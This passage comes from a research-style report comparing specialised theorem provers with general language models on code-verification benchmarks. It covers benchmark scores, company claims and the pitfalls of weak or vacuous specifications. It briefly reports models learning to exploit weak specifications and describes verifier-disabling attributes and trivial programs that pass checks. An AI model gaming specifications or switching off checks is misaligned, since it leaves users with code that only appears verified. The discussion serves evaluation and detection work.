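The system needed six lemmas and over 130 lines for the number-finding example, considerably more than the two-lemma illustration suggests. The first lemma shows that the length of `filterlist` equals the count given by Lean's library function. The proof needs this lemma to apply the library's facts about counting to the program's helper.

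Random testing also showed that 47 of the 427 theorems are false, so no system could have proved more than 380. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 70% of those. CLEVER and AlgoVeri contain specifications without programs, so GPT-5.2 wrote the programs and the team checked them by hand. Even so, 24 of the 47 false theorems come from these two benchmarks. Either the programs had bugs that the check missed, or the specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues later found errors in half of CLEVER's specifications.

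The claimed 2.6-fold improvement is over the best baseline, BFS-Prover-V2, which proved 23.8%. The best general model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 23.6% on CLEVER and less than 20% on the other two benchmarks. The baselines had 128 attempts per problem, but most, including all the general models, had to write each complete proof in one go, without seeing Lean's errors. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from the effects of planning and feedback, and Li and colleagues say that computation was not matched.

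They also compare their 62.3% on AlgoVeri with the 7.8% that Gemini 3 Flash scored there in Lean. But Gemini had to write the programs as well as the proofs, and had at most 15 repair rounds.

### How much the training added

Swapping models in and out of the same search gives a better idea of what the training contributed. These are the results on VERINA's 189 problems:

| Solved | Model that plans | Model that proves |
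|---|---|---|
| 19.6% | None, whole proof at once | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 20.1% | None, whole proof at once | GPT-OSS-120B |
| 44.9% | GPT-OSS-120B | The same model |
| 54.4% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 58.2% | Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 59.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover |
| 68.8% | Goedel-Code-Prover | The same model |

GPT-OSS-120B more than doubled its score when it worked inside the search, with no additional training. The best pair of untrained models solved 54.4% of the problems, and the trained model added 14 percentage points, or 27 problems. The trained model slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 Pro at planning and Gemini 3 Flash at proving, although it is much smaller than most general models and learned from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

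Reinforcement learning accounts for little of Goedel-Code-Prover's gain, raising its score by 1.1 to 3.2 points over fine-tuning alone with the same budgets. Li and colleagues had the resources for only one such training run, so they cannot rule out chance. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect in the Dafny thesis, possibly because that model had more left to learn. Goedel-Code-Prover had already been trained on 432,000 examples from stronger models before reinforcement learning began.

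Extra runs raised the score more than reinforcement learning did. The finished system solved 29.1% of VERINA with one run, 46.0% with ten, and 68.8% with 32. The experiments do not include Qwen3-8B before its fine-tuning, so the total gain over the base model is unknown.

### Why provers trained on mathematics did poorly on code

Four of the baselines were specialised provers trained on large collections of formal proofs, mostly mathematical. Provers of this kind are very strong on competition mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 92.6% of miniF2F, a standard set of olympiad-style problems, in up to 1,024 attempts. On VERINA, the four provers solved between 15.9% and 24.3%, only a little more than the general models' 10.6% to 19.6%. Li and colleagues ran two of the provers up to 1,024 times per problem, but the scores levelled off well before that.

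One reason they give for the gap is the lack of written explanations mentioned earlier, which leaves models poor at choosing lemmas for programs. The models' lemmas are often false or no simpler than the original theorem.

Each program also introduces its own concepts. Mathematicians work with a fairly stable set of objects, such as real numbers and groups, and Mathlib contains thousands of facts about them. A function like `filterlist` exists in only one program, so no library has lemmas about it, and the prover must establish even its most basic properties from scratch.

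The proofs also use different tactics. Proofs in competition mathematics rely on tactics such as `linarith`, which derives inequalities from other inequalities. Proofs about programs more often need induction over lists, case splits, or general automation such as `grind`. A prover trained on mathematics may pick the wrong tactic even for an easy lemma.

These explanations are plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test them separately. The format may also explain much of the weak results, since a system that writes a whole proof without feedback cannot find out that a lemma is missing. General models without special training did just as badly under the same conditions.

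Scores on NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 verification conditions from real software, follow the same pattern but are even lower. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results. With eight attempts per problem, specialised provers solved 2.2% to 3.0% of the conditions (at most 18), and general models solved 0% to 1.7% (at most 10).

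### What companies claim for their provers

Several companies known for mathematics report far better results on code. The three claims below all concern VERINA and come from the companies themselves.

Harmonic says that its prover Aristotle "resolved" 96.8% of the benchmark. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* breaks this down into 160 theorems proved and 23 shown to be false, out of 189. Counting only the proved theorems gives a score of 84.7%.

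One of the false theorems concerns a program that returns the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with *k* = 2. The numbers 4 and 1 both appear twice, and the program does not follow the specification's rule for ordering ties. Harmonic blames the specification. Such a refutation is useful because it shows a developer that either the program or the specification needs fixing.

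Aristotle proved this refutation with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Goedel-Code-Prover's evaluation rejected such proofs because they bypass the kernel's checking. The risk is small here because anyone can check the example by hand.

If 23 of the benchmark's 189 theorems are false, at most 166 (87.8%) can be proved. Any higher score must include refutations or come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

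Axiom's AxiomProver reportedly scored 187 of 189, or 99%. Carina Hong, the company's chief executive, gave the figure in an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, and Axiom had not officially published it at the time. Latent Space labels the score as proof generation but describes the task as writing both code and proof. It is unclear whether the 187 include refutations or how many attempts AxiomProver made.

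In *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (May 2026), Logical Intelligence claims that its system Aleph scores 100% on VERINA and says that VERINA's creators independently confirmed the result. The company gives neither the budget nor the number of refutations.

### What the companies' systems run on

These scores would be better evidence about special training if the companies explained what they had trained. In its announcement, Harmonic says only that it used the version of Aristotle available through its public API.

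Axiom's system learned from proofs of mathematical problems, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). The company presents its VERINA result as transfer learning, meaning that a skill learned in one area works in another. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Axiom, goes further, saying the model had no training on software engineering, computers or code. That is hard to take literally, because Lean is a programming language and many Lean proofs are about functions and lists. If the claim is broadly true, it weakens the argument that mathematical provers fail on code because code is unfamiliar to them. But Axiom has not named the underlying model, and a language model with ordinary pretraining has usually been trained on a lot of code.

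Logical Intelligence has described Aleph differently at different times:

- In a press release from December 2025, Logical Intelligence said that it had built Aleph on top of a large language model as an internal tool.
- In a post about PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, Logical Intelligence called Aleph an "orchestration layer" that calls "currently standard LLMs" to plan, prove and refine. It had paired Aleph with GPT-5.2 for that test and solved 668 problems.
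- In May 2026, in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), the company said it had used models like ChatGPT for "various research and training tasks" while building Aleph.
- By August 2026, in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), it said that it had fine-tuned Aleph specifically for proving properties of code.

These statements could all be true if the company added a fine-tuned model to a system that first ran on general ones, but they don't establish which version scored 100% on VERINA. Judging by the PutnamBench results, a harness around GPT-5.2 was already a very strong prover.

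Such scores can also be expensive to achieve. In its August run, which solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, Logical Intelligence spent an average of about $74 and six hours per problem, with 2,538 calls to Lean. The most expensive problem cost $1,469. VERINA's short programs probably need much less, but without cost figures it is hard to judge whether a system is practical for everyday use.

| System | Score on VERINA | Refutations included? | Model, as described by the company |
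|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 183 of 189 | Yes, 23 | Not named |
| AxiomProver | 187 of 189 | Not stated | Learned from mathematical proofs; underlying model not named |
| Aleph | 100% | Not stated | Standard models at first; later "fine-tuned" for code |

### A general model that needed no extra training

In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, reported that a general model could do as well as specially trained ones. Their system, EasyProver, is a harness around Anthropic's Fable 5. It is given a theorem and only has to write the proof, but it may instead prove that the theorem is false.

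EasyProver keeps old errors from filling up the prompt by dividing the work among agents, whereas AxDafny used notes. An agent can hand a lemma or an alternative approach to a helper agent, which starts with an empty prompt and its own copy of the project. The helper can make dozens of attempts and then return only the finished lemma or a counterexample. Helpers can start their own helpers, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 of them.

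Each agent can also try many tactics on the same goal at once. The tool returns only the one that worked, so in one example the model read about 30 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 30,000. Once an agent submits a complete proof, a separate program checks that the theorem has not changed and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The table lists EasyProver's results alongside those of the other kinds of system. The earlier columns include only proofs, while EasyProver's include both proofs and refutations.

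| Benchmark | General models, whole proofs | Provers trained mainly on mathematics | Goedel-Code-Prover | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 10.6–19.6% | 15.9–24.3% | 68.8% | 100% |
| CLEVER | 11.2–23.6% | 23.0–25.5% | 54.0% | 79.0% of 143 tasks |
| AlgoVeri (Lean) | 5.2–18.2% | 19.5–23.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 0–1.7% | 2.2–3.0% | not tested | 99.5% |
| Attempts | 128 (8 on NTP4VC) | 128 (8 on NTP4VC) | 32 | 1 |

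A single "attempt" by EasyProver can involve hundreds of agents, so the last row understates its budget. The CLEVER figure leaves out 18 tasks that did not translate to the version of Lean used. Counting those as failures would lower it to about 70%.

EasyProver proved 588 conditions and refuted 9 on NTP4VC, the only one of the four benchmarks for which Ganguly and colleagues give a breakdown. Specialised provers had managed at most 18 when the benchmark was new, so special training was not necessary for this progress. It is unclear how much of the gain came from Fable 5 and how much from the harness, because Ganguly and colleagues did not test the model with Lean but without their harness. Each configuration would have needed a complete run over the benchmarks.

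Public benchmarks may also have entered the model's training data. Partly for this reason, and partly because EasyProver had almost exhausted the existing tests, the team built a source of new problems called AEGIS. It is also a possible answer to the shortage of verified code, because a machine can produce such problems without expert help:

1. A coding agent writes a Rust solution to a LeetCode problem, and the solution has to pass the problem's tests.
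2. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. Both versions must give the same outputs on the same inputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 got this far.
3. Another agent writes theorems about the Lean program, some of them deliberately false. This produced 11,533 statements.
4. EasyProver tries to prove or refute each statement.

These theorems are much harder than VERINA's because the translation keeps the details of real Rust. An addition may overflow and an index may fall outside the array, so each such operation returns either a value or a failure, and the proof must show that it never fails. The translation also turns loops and array updates into explicit functions, which the proof must handle.

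The team tested EasyProver on 2,000 of the statements, leaving out those written to be false and those that random tests had already refuted. Given 30 minutes for each, it proved 1,054 (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases, such as an empty input, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts. Its success rate was 66.7% on easy LeetCode problems and 37.6% on hard ones. EasyProver neither proved nor refuted the remaining statements, some of which may be false.

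Ganguly and colleagues propose using AEGIS for reinforcement learning but have not yet done so. The prover would earn a reward for each proof or refutation, and the agent that writes the theorems would earn one when its statement turned out true or false as requested. Because a separate agent writes the theorem, the prover cannot choose an easier one. But the theorem-writing agent would earn the most from safe, unambitious statements, so the training would depend heavily on the filter that removes trivial ones. A similar problem arose in the Dafny thesis, where models learned to exploit weak specifications.

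## Separating general ability from special training

EasyProver, which uses a general model, scored 100% on VERINA, against 68.8% for the specialised Goedel-Code-Prover. It also had a newer model, a more elaborate harness and a far larger budget, so the scores alone don't show whether its lead comes from using a general model.

### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is that models get better at proofs because they get better at reasoning, programming and using tools in general. In that case:

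- New general models should score higher on proof benchmarks even when their developers have done no work on proofs.
- Models should rank in roughly the same order in Dafny, Verus and Lean, because the same ability decides the score in all three.
- Specialised provers should lose their lead as general models improve.

The other explanation is that the ability comes mainly from training on proofs. If so, a small model trained on proofs should stay ahead of much larger general models with the same harness and budget, and general models should get better at proofs mainly when their developers add proofs to the training.

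Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has given a model special training in verification, so a rising score is hard to interpret by itself. The best general model's score on DafnyBench rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1, which could be due to general progress or to more Dafny in the training data. Rankings and direct comparisons with provers are easier to check.

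### Nine models ranked in Dafny and Lean

The overall scores of the nine general models that Bursuc and colleagues tested in 2025 give one ranking for Dafny and one for Lean:

| Model | Dafny score | Dafny rank | Lean score | Lean rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 1 | 10.7% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 2 | 5.7% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 3 | 17.9% | 1 | 4 |
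| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 4 | 11.9% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 5 | 10.9% | 3 | 4 |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 6 | 4.2% | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 7 | 1.6% | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 8 | 0.7% | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 9 | 0.0% | 9 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and a rank difference *d* for each, the formula is:

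```
ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))
  = 1 − 6 · 30 / (9 · 80)
  = 0.75
```

The same calculation gives 0.75 for Dafny and Verus, and 0.88 for Verus and Lean. Models that do well in one language therefore tend to do well in the others, as the general-ability explanation predicts.

The correlation of 0.75 is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.95. The models also come from only six companies, so they are not nine independent cases. The correlation is high mainly because the four weakest models are in the same order in both languages. Among the five strongest, it is −0.5. The top four Dafny scores lie within three points of each other, so small changes in score can shift the correlation. If GPT-5 had scored 1.5 points higher in Dafny, the correlation for all nine would have been 0.87.

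The ranking of models can also depend on the harness. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 university competition problems in Lean. Opus did better in AxProverBase, an existing simple loop. Gemini did better at the same budget in h1, the harness the team built at Meta, because Gemini used the tools and stored context more efficiently.

Even a precise correlation would not separate general ability from special training, since special training could produce one too. A company that can afford better general training can usually also afford more proof data, and its models would then rank high in every language.

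### Ordinary coding scores and proof scores

If general programming skill drives proof ability, a model's ordinary coding score should predict its proof score. No published study seems to correlate the two across many models. VeriContest comes closest, because it tested ten models on writing both code and proofs for the same problems.

The best models hardly differ on either task. GPT-5.5 wrote working code from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The four highest proof-only scores are between 12.5% and 13.8%. With scores this close, a correlation between the two tasks among these models would mostly reflect chance.

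Later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 got much better proof results than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. Coding skill of the kind these tests measure can't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.5's coding score was already close to 100%. The improvement may have come from better reasoning over long proofs, or from familiarity with Verus or with the published reference proofs.

Model size is a poor predictor too. When Erfan and colleagues asked six models to write verified Dafny programs from only an English description, only Gemma 4-31B produced any. GPT-OSS-120B, which has about four times as many weights, produced none at any of the settings they tried. They guess that Gemma's pretraining contained more formal or algorithmic material, which would support the special-training explanation, but they had not seen the pretraining data.

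### ProofBench

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) puts general models and commercial provers on one leaderboard. It has 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, each stated in English and in Lean. The task is only to prove the statement. A general model has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib and run Lean code, and it can submit once.

In May 2026, the specialised prover Aristotle scored 71% and the general model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69%. Vals AI has since revised the benchmark and warns that scores from different revisions are not comparable. On version 1.1, the results on 29 October 2026 included these:

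| System | Kind | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100% | $2.70 |
| Aleph | Specialised | 100% | $9.35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99% | $0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General | 89% | $0.17 |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 86% | Not recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 83% | $1.44 |
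| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 26% | $0.78 |

The two specialised systems had an advantage over the general models because they could write separate lemmas, whereas a general model had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle also had web access, which Vals AI could not switch off, and searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. It solved all 40 problems on which it did not search. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, leaves Aristotle off its chart.

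Aleph scored 99 in its first run, with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem. Its developer, Logical Intelligence, then asked for a second run with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph solved the last problem for $113. Vals AI still describes that problem, a theorem in algebraic geometry, as one that Aristotle proved and no language model did. Three general models now have perfect scores, so that note presumably predates their runs.

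The provers have therefore lost their lead over the best general models on this test, as the general-ability explanation predicts. The scores of successive general models mostly fit this explanation too. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 77% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 99%.

But some model families' scores fell in newer versions. Grok scored 31% in version 4.5, 51% in 4.6 and 26% in 4.7, and Gemini Flash fell from 58% to 48% between versions 3.7 and 3.8. Such large drops would be surprising if proof skill just followed general progress. They could reflect changes in how much proof material the developers used in training, but they could also reflect changes in how often the models submitted an answer. Vals AI found that many models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16% because it rarely submitted, though nearly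 all the proofs it did submit were correct.

### Comparisons that hold something fixed

The most direct evidence on the effect of special training comes from comparing versions of one model. *MathAdv* (2026) tests DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on mathematics problems in Lean. The base version, which had already trained on Lean and other formal languages, solved 1.25%. Fine-tuning on proofs raised this to 9.06%, and reinforcement learning on proofs then raised it to 11.25%, nine times the base score. Adding a search procedure raised it to 16.56%. General models such as GPT-5.4 did only modestly well on the same problems, although they are much larger.

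Provers compare less favourably when different models get the same budget. *ProofGap* (2026) tests models on 280 single steps missing from Lean proofs, allowing eight attempts per step of up to 8,192 tokens each. The best specialised prover filled 39.6% of the gaps, while the weakest general model, GLM-5.2, filled 65.0%. In another comparison, though, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not ahead of the provers. The same token budget also gives a large general model far more computation than one of the provers, which has only 8 billion weights.

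Before their CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues ran a preliminary test on programs rather than mathematics, using proof-only tasks without known errors. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 proved 31 of 32 programs from CLEVER, Aristotle proved 28, and the specialised model Kimina-Prover proved 7. On VERINA, Aristotle came within four problems of Claude Code.

| Task and source | Model | Special training | Harness and budget | Score |
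|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean mathematics, *MathAdv* | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base version | Before fine-tuning | No search | 1.25% |
| | Same model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No search | 11.25% |
| VERINA proofs, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | None added | Planning and proving search | 54.4% |
| | Goedel-Code-Prover, from Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same search | 68.8% |
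| VERINA proofs, Li and colleagues | General models | None added | 128 attempts, mostly whole proofs | 10.6–19.6% |
| | Provers trained on mathematics | Large sets of formal proofs | 128 attempts, mostly whole proofs | 15.9–24.3% |
| VERINA proofs, Sosso and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None disclosed | Claude Code, three attempts | 136 of 183 |
| | Aristotle | Specialised, model not named | Its own harness | 132 of 183 |
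| | Kimina-Prover-72B | Formal proofs | One attempt, no feedback | 34 of 183 |
| Single proof steps, *ProofGap* | GLM-5.2 | None disclosed | Eight attempts | 65.0% |
| | Best specialised prover | Formal proofs | Eight attempts | 39.6% |
| Graduate algebra in Lean, Moalla and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | None disclosed | h1, up to $14.35 per problem | 43 of 100 |
| | Leanstral 1.5 | Specialised | Published result, budget not matched | 34 of 100 |

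Special training clearly helps when the starting model or the search is the same. It helped much less when the comparison was with a newer general model. Goedel-Code-Prover was well ahead of two general models in the same search. Provers trained on mathematics had a small lead over general models when both had 128 attempts. General models were ahead of the provers in the table's other comparisons.

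The h1 results also show how quickly general models improve in an unchanged harness. On the graduate algebra problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 per problem, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the best formal prover solved less than 19% of a subset of PutnamBench. In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 in h1 had solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with one long run for each. The budgets were very different, but GPT-5.5 is a general model and used no lemma-planning scheme or separate prover.

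### What special training does not carry over to

Provers also do worse on tasks unlike their training data. *SorryDB* (2026) tests them on unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. The specialised Goedel Prover did relatively well on projects that are benchmarks and worse on the others. Its training was mostly competition mathematics and used an older version of Lean. Different provers solved different problems, so together they solved more than any one alone.

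*LeanCat* (2025) is a set of 100 problems in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Specialised provers solved almost none of its medium and hard problems. General models also did poorly, though a harness that searches for relevant lemmas doubled the pass rate.

Some of the Lean problems in applied mathematics in *Construction-Verification* (2026) require the model to define a data structure before proving anything about it. Specialised provers matched or beat general models on ordinary theorems, but they often ignored this instruction and tried to fit the whole solution into a single theorem. A Lean program is also a definition, so a prover that does this would fail a code-and-proof task even if it could prove the theorem. This may be one reason why developers usually test specialised provers on proof-only tasks.

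*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) pairs a general model such as GPT-5 with a specialised one such as DeepSeek Prover, and each writes a candidate proof. The general model makes better use of a project's own definitions but sometimes writes invalid Lean. The specialised model is better at Lean's syntax and tactics but worse at handling a long project file.

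### Budgets, exposure and undisclosed training

Researchers often compare systems at the same number of attempts, but what counts as an attempt varies widely. Moalla and colleagues describe two systems that both report results for a single attempt. One allows up to 16 revisions of a proof plan per attempt, and the other allows 50 rounds of work by an agent. Comparing token counts can also be misleading, because output tokens can cost 100 times as much as input that the provider has already stored.

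A weak baseline can also make a specialised workflow look more necessary than it is. Goedel-Architect, the system with the 16 revisions, assigns separate agents to prove the lemmas in a plan. In its developers' tests, a simpler loop around DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems, even with 32 attempts. The same model in h1 solved 89.0% of the full set in one run each. That was slightly more than Goedel-Architect's best result with the model, at an estimated cost of $1.08 per problem instead of $1.47.

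Newer general models may also have memorized published solutions, which could account for part of their gains on VERINA, CLEVER and VeriContest. Other results are hard to explain this way, because ProofBench's problems are private, and GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 settled eight research problems that a public collection had listed as open, out of 236 the team tried.

Undisclosed training is the most serious difficulty, because a company can train a general model on as many proofs as it likes, which undermines the distinction between general and specialized models. General models have almost certainly seen some Lean, since Mathlib is public and a model can't write valid Lean without having seen any. Outsiders don't know whether companies also train these models on proofs deliberately, for example through reinforcement learning in which Lean checks the model's proofs.

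There is some indirect evidence that labs train their general models specifically on formal proofs. DeepSeek and Google DeepMind have both built specialised provers, so they have the proof data and tools to train their general models in the same way. The low scores for Lean's new `mvcgen` notation in 2025 also suggest that general models depend heavily on the Lean they saw in training.

None of this is a disclosure of how the models were trained. Bursuc and colleagues' remark that Lean training is mostly mathematics is a guess, as is Erfan and colleagues' remark about Gemma. Impressive results do not reveal the training either. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof has about 17 million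 lines of Lean, and the non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and had "full confidence" in it. This shows that a general model can contribute to formal proofs of this size, but not how much proof training it needed.

A company could test the effect of proof training directly by training two copies of a general model, one without any proof material, and running both in the same harness. Without such a test, a new general model's higher score is evidence that its developer's whole training process works, including any training on proofs.

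### How far provers depend on general models

The claim that specialised provers depend on general models can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs.

Some provers start from a general model's weights. Goedel-Code-Prover began as Qwen3-8B, and the Dafny models in the MIT thesis began as open-source models. This dependence is well established where developers name their starting point, but Harmonic and Axiom do not name theirs. Special training can still matter a great deal. Even after extra pretraining on formal languages, the base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved barely 1% of the *MathAdv* problems, and most of its later gain came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on proofs.

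A prover may also learn from proofs that a stronger general model wrote. The clearest case is Goedel-Code-Prover, which learned from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. It still beat strong general models using the same search, so a model trained this way can outperform them, at least for a time. The Dafny thesis shows that provers can avoid this kind of dependence, since its models improved by trying tasks and learning from the verifier's verdicts. There is too little information to tell whether commercial provers depend on general models in this way.

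The 2026 results for Lean mostly support the strongest claim, that specialised provers have no lasting lead over general models. Provers trained on mathematics were slightly ahead of general models on VERINA when both had 128 attempts per problem, and Goedel-Code-Prover was far ahead of both groups in March. By October, EasyProver had passed it using a general model, and on ProofBench the best specialised system only tied with general models that cost much less. However, most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and perfect scores do not show which systems would lead on harder problems. Few developers have trained specialised provers for Dafny or Verus, so there is little to compare in those languages.

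These results leave open whether general models reached this level without training on proofs. They do suggest that a developer who trains a prover today should expect general models to catch up, possibly within months. The developer would have to recover the training cost before then or offer something else, such as a small model that a company can run cheaply on its own machines. Even that cost advantage is uncertain, since GPT-6 Luna solved 64% of ProofBench at four cents per problem.

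## What a machine-checked proof leaves unproved

Most of the success rates above count a task as solved when the verifier accepts the answer, which shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a program can pass and still do the wrong thing. This risk is greatest when a model writes both the specification and the code.

### A verified sort that loses the list

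This Dafny method should sort a list of integers. Its postcondition requires that no element of the result is larger than a later one:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

If a method's postcondition requires only that its output be sorted, Dafny accepts a version that returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the postcondition holds.

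Requiring the result to have the same length as the input is not enough, because for the input 3, 7, 5 the method could return 0, 0, 0. Also requiring every number in the result to occur in the input would still allow 3, 3, 3. The missing line is `ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`, which requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

Any test on a non-empty list would reveal the error in this program, but many gaps are harder to see. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model wrote a postcondition that fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection. For the collection [[1, 2], [3]], returning [9] would satisfy this postcondition. The function may well be correct in such a case, but the proof does not show that it is.

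### Weak, contradictory and mistranslated specifications

A contradictory precondition makes any proof trivial. If `Sort` required a list that is both empty and non-empty, Dafny would accept any method body, because no input could satisfy the precondition. Other verified code could not call the method, since the caller would have to prove the precondition, but unverified code could. A contradictory postcondition rules out correct programs, as happened in some of CLEVER's faulty references.

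Wang and colleagues measured how often models write faulty specifications. Five general models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, wrote Verus specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust functions, using AutoVerus and three similar systems. Verus accepted 7,081 usable files. The team checked each specification for vacuity, tried it on examples and compared it with a reference. Of the accepted files, 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% failed at least one. For the rest, some checks did not finish.

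Only 104 files had completely vacuous specifications. Most failures came from the comparison with the reference, and in over half of the failing files the only evidence was that Verus could not prove the two specifications equivalent. This evidence is weak because the solver can also fail to prove true statements. There was stronger evidence against about 24% of the accepted files, either a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity. The models are also older, so current models may do better.

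Translating specifications between languages adds errors. Bursuc and colleagues manually checked five successful solutions for each combination of language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Many of the weak ones were in Verus, where some of the big-number specifications differed from the Dafny originals. A language model had already compared every translation with its source without catching these errors. But the sample has at most 125 solutions, all successful. Weak specifications are easier to meet, so they are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole.

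*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses only 423 of that benchmark's 6,368 Lean tasks. For this kind of reason, it leaves out the groups whose specifications came from English documentation, informal Python code or, in part, GitHub. A language model also translated at least one of the groups it keeps, so the selection only reduces the problem.

### Easy solutions and disabled checks

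A trivial program can satisfy a weak specification. The models in Bursuc and colleagues' sample gave trivial programs where the specification allowed it, and the verifier accepted them. Evaluators can catch such programs only by reading the program itself, as the second model in AlgoVeri's semantic filter does.

Switching off the verifier is easier to detect because it is visible in the code. Besides `assume`, Dafny has the attributes `{:axiom}`, which lets a lemma stand without proof, and `{:verify false}`, which exempts a definition from checking. An evaluator who searches for forbidden commands has to know all of them. The check can be more exact in Lean, which can list every axiom a finished proof depends on, so the evaluator can compare that list with the permitted axioms.

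### Accepted programs with almost nothing to prove

A program can also pass because it has no real specification, without any cheating by the model. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up three conditions, each of which can fail separately:

- The verifier accepts the program and its proof.
- The proof concerns the specification. They test this by requiring at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate from the specification file.
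- The specification matches what the user asked for. They test this by running the program on hidden tests, and by checking whether the postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

To study the second condition, they rebuilt a 2025 system by Yue Li and two co-authors that writes Python by way of Dafny. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times per problem, on three sets of Python exercises. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers, but only 1.9% of those had a postcondition that mentioned the specification. On the other two sets, Dafny accepted 97.2% and 92.2% of the answers, and 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted answers had such a postcondition.

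The system's prompt is a plausible cause, although the experiment did not separate its effect from those of the model and the rest of the system. The prompt's worked example is a method with no postcondition, followed by `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude's answers followed this pattern.

The 1.9% figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because the test behind it rejects useful postconditions written directly in the method, such as one requiring the result to be twice the input. The test also passes a predicate that is always true. A fairer measure is the share of accepted answers with no postcondition, which was between 89% and 95%. For those, Dafny proved little more than that the program is well formed and stops. The evidence that most of the programs were right comes mainly from HumanEval's ordinary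 tests, which 92.6% of the answers passed.

For the third condition, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which writes Rust by way of Dafny and rejects any component that fails the postcondition test. Of its fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) still failed hidden tests on a set of simple Rust tasks, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation to Rust, faulty tests and resource limits, but the team did not separate them. Resource limits may explain some of the failures, since the verified AxDafny programs that failed their tests had all run out of time or memory.

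Even when a program was right, its proof often covered less than the task. Of the 1,316 answers to LeetCode problems that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) also met VeriContest's conditions for the specification.

### What the proof takes on trust

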